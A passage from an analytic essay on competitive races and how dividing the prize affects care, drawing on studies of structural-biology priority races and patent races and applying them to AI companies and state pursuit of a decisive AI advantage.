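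Companies and states also differ from a person who plays alone for 20 minutes, because they have boards, lawyers, regulators and employees who may object, and they can negotiate with rivals they have watched for years. Using language models as players doesn't make the experiments more realistic in these respects. Running one model a thousand times gives a more precise estimate of how that model responds to one prompt, but it doesn't add a thousand independent decision-makers. Such runs are useful for finding flaws in a game before people play it, and for predicting what an AI agent would do if a company let it make such choices.

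## Evidence from real races in science and the AI industry

Modelers assume a prize and calculate how careful the competitors will be, but researchers studying a real race have to measure both. They have done this well for one field of science, where teams often race to publish the same discovery. The evidence about AI companies is much more limited, partly because their race isn't over.

### What second place is worth in science

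Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Each problem has one right answer, so two teams can easily write nearly the same paper. Most journals require a team to deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive keeps the structure hidden from rivals until publication, usually two to six months later.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive's dates to identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, the losing team had already deposited its structure when a rival's became public, so it hadn't copied the rival and would probably have come first without it. About 5% of the projects in the archive were in such a race.

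In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but Irvine's structure became public two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

On average, the losing paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winning one, so the two split their citations about 56 to 44. Most of the difference comes from where the papers are published. Losing papers are about 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but the citation gap between papers in the same journal is only 4%. Scientists on losing teams also later receive about 20% fewer citations to their other work, and novices receive 34% fewer.

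Better teams might both win more races and attract more citations, which would make losing look worse than it is. Hill and Stein therefore compare teams within the same race and adjust for their experience, past output and university. Winning projects came from a top-50 university more often than losing ones (28% versus 22%), so the order of finish isn't purely random. But the winners' and losers' structures were nearly equal in technical quality, and when two labs had similar reputations, the winner still got about 55% of the citations.

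Reputation affects the split of citations more than the order of finish does. When a well-known lab races an obscure one, the well-known lab can expect 65% of the citations if it wins and 54% if it loses. The obscure lab can expect 46% if it wins and 35% if it loses. Each gains about 11 percentage points by coming first, much the same as in a race between equals. Fame raises a lab's share whether it wins or loses, so it has little effect on the prize spread.

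Scientists expect losing to be far worse than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists about a promising project that a rival might beat to publication:

| | All projects in the archive | Projects most like the one in the survey | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that the loser still publishes | 85% | 98% | 67% |
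| Loser's shortfall in citations | 21% | 14% | 59% |

A shortfall of 59% means a split of about 71 to 29, so the scientists believed the prize spread was 42 points out of 100, when it was really about 12. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not." Only 9% of the people invited answered the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply, but the gap between the believed and real spreads is large.

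A mistake of this size could change how people compete. In the two-team example with a 20% risk of disaster, a 71–29 split produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a 56–44 split is close to the point where being careful is best whatever the rival does. The example's numbers are invented, but in any race competitors respond to the prize spread they believe exists. Dividing a prize more evenly will make them more careful only if they know about the change and trust it.

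### Do rivals make scientists less careful?

A companion study, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), examines whether competition lowers the quality of research. A scientist who spends longer on a protein structure can make it more accurate but runs a greater risk that a rival will publish first. Important proteins attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush the most important work.

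They tested this on about 20,000 structures, using standard measures of how precise the data are and how well the proposed shape fits them. To measure a protein's importance, they predicted its citations from facts that scientists would have known before starting, such as the species it comes from and how many papers had already discussed it. Scientists finished important structures about two and a half months faster than unimportant ones, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how much quality typically varies between structures.)

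Adjusting for protein size reduces the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%, which suggests that the effect isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to work with. The pattern also holds among structures from the same lead scientist, so it isn't only because careless people choose important projects.

A stronger test uses structural-genomics groups, which governments and other funders pay to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers about only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they gain much less from being first. They spend slightly longer on important proteins, while other scientists spend less time on them. For these proteins, quality falls by about 0.3 standard deviations in the structural-genomics groups and 0.65 among other scientists. If important proteins are equally hard for both, the difference of about 0.4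 is the effect of competing for credit.

Hill and Stein also made other comparisons, and the results vary a good deal:

| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important proteins against unimportant ones | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern in structural-genomics groups | 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
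| Human proteins against others | 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Projects in a recorded race against the rest | 5 months less | Almost none |
| Survey: a rival is likely against unlikely | 6 months less | 3.4% lower score for planned checks |

The comparison in the fourth row is the most direct, and it shows almost no effect on quality. Hill and Stein argue that it understates the effect, because scientists rush when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. The archive records only rivals who finished at nearly the same time. Their survey supports this. Structural biologists put the chance that another team was doing very similar work at 57% even for an ordinary project, but fewer than one structure in ten was in a recorded race.

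The comparison with human proteins is meant to get around this problem. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein assume that this is the only reason for their lower quality. That assumption may not hold, because a scientist might also hurry to finish a human protein to help with a new medicine. If the whole effect came from recorded races, the certainty of a race would lower quality by an implausible seven standard deviations. Either the fear of rivals also affects many projects outside the recorded races, or something else about human proteins lowers quality too.

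The survey experiment has the cleanest design because it randomly assigned what each person read. Some of the 309 structural biologists read that a rival was probably working on the same project, and others read that one probably wasn't. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only slightly fewer checks, although the drop was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running extra ones. In a larger version with more than 8,000 researchers, competition also reduced planned checks in most other fields. The situation was imaginary, though, and people may not have wanted to admit that they would cut corners.

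Together, the results give good evidence that rivalry makes scientists work faster and fairly good evidence that it makes them less careful. The structural-genomics comparison is the most useful for the question of prizes because the two groups of scientists differ in what they gain by being first. They also differ in funding, goals and the proteins they choose, so the comparison isn't a perfect test.

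Scientists can usually redo rushed work. Later teams redid many of the rushed structures, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or about $120,000 per structure. The repetition is wasteful, but a poor structure doesn't destroy the winner's career or the rest of the field. After a shared disaster in an AI race, there might be nobody able to redo the work. That danger gives AI developers a stronger reason to be careful than structural biologists have, so the effect may not be the same size in AI as in biology.

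### What the loser of a patent race keeps

Even patent races are not always winner-take-all. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that the loser often gets a patent too. Only one inventor can own an invention, but two companies rarely invent exactly the same thing. The first to apply gets the part they share, and the other can still claim whatever is different about its own version.

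A patent application normally stays secret for 18 months, so two companies can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. Thompson and Kuhn looked for pairs of applications filed close together where an examiner rejected claims in the later one because they were already in the earlier one. By this measure, 10% to 11% of patents are in a race. Winners do 14% more related research afterwards than losers, and MIT Sloan reports that losers are almost three times as likely to abandon the invention.

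Thompson and Kuhn found no difference in profits between companies that won a race and companies that lost one. Large companies enter many races and win about as often as they lose, so a single result hardly matters to them. Thompson and Kuhn did not measure what the loser's narrower patent earns, so there is no patent figure to compare with the 56–44 split in citations.

Hong (2024) finds that companies that lose a patent race later pursue more innovation than companies that win, especially when shareholders want quick results and can put pressure on the chief executive. A manager's prize spread may therefore be wider than the company's, because the manager could be fired over a defeat that does the company little harm.

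### Has one company won the AI market?

By September 2026, no single AI company had won the commercial prize. Five American developers signed the White House accord that month, and all of them were still building advanced models. But a few companies hold much of the market. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington national security think tank, describes "meaningful concentration" both among companies that make AI models and among those that supply chips and data centres. It warns that concentration could increase if individual companies combine these activities or if the main companies finance one another.

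CNAS considers the future market for models very uncertain. Customers might settle for cheap models that are good enough, which would leave little profit for the company with the best one. They might also choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In either case, a company could win the technical race and earn only a modest commercial prize.

Some of the money from AI goes to companies that aren't competing to build the best model. In May 2026, CNAS noted that chip companies had already earned substantial revenues from AI, while fundamental questions remained about how AI developers would become profitable. A chip company can sell to every developer, so it profits whoever wins. Race models with two or more competing teams leave out these suppliers. Chip revenues don't show how the developers will divide the rest of the money.

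Even exact market shares would not show how much companies gain from haste. As in the contests for proportional shares, companies that divide a market can still race hard if customers move quickly to whoever is ahead. To estimate the prize spread, a researcher would need to know how sales change when one company gets ahead and how long the change lasts.

The type of customer also affects how much care competition encourages. CNAS expects governments and businesses to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge how safe a product is and don't bear all the harm it may cause. A company competing for a bank's business might therefore gain from better testing, at least for faults that would hurt the bank, but it might gain more from a quick release when competing for the public's attention.

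### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

The prize that worries many governments is military and political power. A state would have a decisive advantage if its AI let it overpower every rival. Current revenues can't measure how likely this is, because a company might earn a great deal from office software with no military use, or keep its most powerful system for its own research and earn nothing from it directly.

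The argument that such an advantage is likely starts with AI that can do AI research. Each generation would help to build a better one, and progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months would be worth years of ordinary development. In a 2023 survey, more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The leading state might then be able to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that could stop any attack. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation that now protects weaker states.

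*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum with Matthew Rendall, sets out several doubts about this argument. Manufacturing new technology and training militaries to use it could take much longer than inventing it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent opponent. Other writers expect spies to copy the leader's advances before those advances can make much difference.

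The three philosophers and political scientists object mainly to racing for a decisive advantage, because of the risks of defeat, war and loss of control. They don't conclude that such an advantage is impossible. Its possibility makes each of these dangers worse, so someone who thinks it likely has more reason both to want the prize and to fear the race.

A false belief in such an advantage could be nearly as harmful as a true one. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may still fire first in a crisis. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. These statements show what some American leaders believe about the prize. Structural biologists, who had seen hundreds of races in their field, still overestimated the penalty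 for losing by a factor of nearly three. No government has seen a race to superintelligence end, so governments' estimates could be wrong by much more, in either direction.

### What companies say and do about their rivals

In 2026, Hassabis conditionally supported a pause and Amodei called for slower progress. This suggests that some leaders of AI companies see drawbacks to the race. But neither statement committed a company to slowing down, and a company that is ahead might also welcome a rule that keeps its rivals behind.

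Other leaders want to slow only some of their competitors. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals." Such actions would widen the gap between the United States and China. Depending on the model, a wider gap can let the leader be more careful or make the laggard more reckless.

CNAS notes that the safeguards companies build into their models need continual investment and are left to each company's discretion. A company could therefore weaken them when a rival pulls ahead. This is an inference from incentives, and showing that a company had done so would require a record of the decision or a first-hand account.

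In one clear case, a company held back. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had found a dangerous number of ways to attack software through previously unknown flaws, and it did not release the model to the public. Anthropic had rivals and gave up some possible sales, so competition doesn't always force a company to release what it builds.

It is harder to tell whether the decision slowed the race, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own work, including developing the next one. CNAS warns that governments find the risks of such internal use difficult to manage. Holding a model back can protect the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it does little about the danger from further development unless the company slows that too. In most of the race models, a more careful team falls behind, but a company that delays only the public release may not.

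Experts consider competition dangerous, but their opinions aren't a record of what companies have done. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts ranked competition between developers or states among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were, and a chance of between 5% and 10% if organisations took practical precautions. The definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so these figures don't estimate the chance of human extinction.

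### Why these records can't isolate the prize

To find out how the division of the prize affects how careful competitors are, a researcher would want to compare races that differ only in that division. The AI industry offers only one race, and almost everything in it changes at once. As models improve, the possible profits grow, but so do the dangers, the number of customers, government attention and the companies' knowledge of how to test their systems. A company may shorten its tests because it fears a rival or because it has found a quicker way to do the same checks.

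Haste can have causes other than rivalry. During its trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half a dose. Hill and Stein think extreme time pressure probably caused the mistake. Several companies were racing to produce a vaccine, but people were dying every day, so even a company with no competitors would have had good reason to hurry. AI companies have similar mixed motives if they believe their products will cure diseases or protect their country.

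The public record is also uneven. A company has good reason to announce that it held back a dangerous model but little reason to announce that it skipped a test. Counting the known cases of each would therefore make companies look more careful than they are. Leaks and press reports could bias the count the other way, since reporters are more likely to write about a skipped test than about one carried out as planned.

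Scientific publishing may offer a better test of sharing the prize. Some journals now have a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same result. This gives the loser a larger share of the credit without changing the science. Researchers could estimate how much a more even split reduces rushing by comparing the quality of work before and after the change, in fields where such journals are common and fields where they are rare. No AI company has faced a comparable change in what it would get for coming second.
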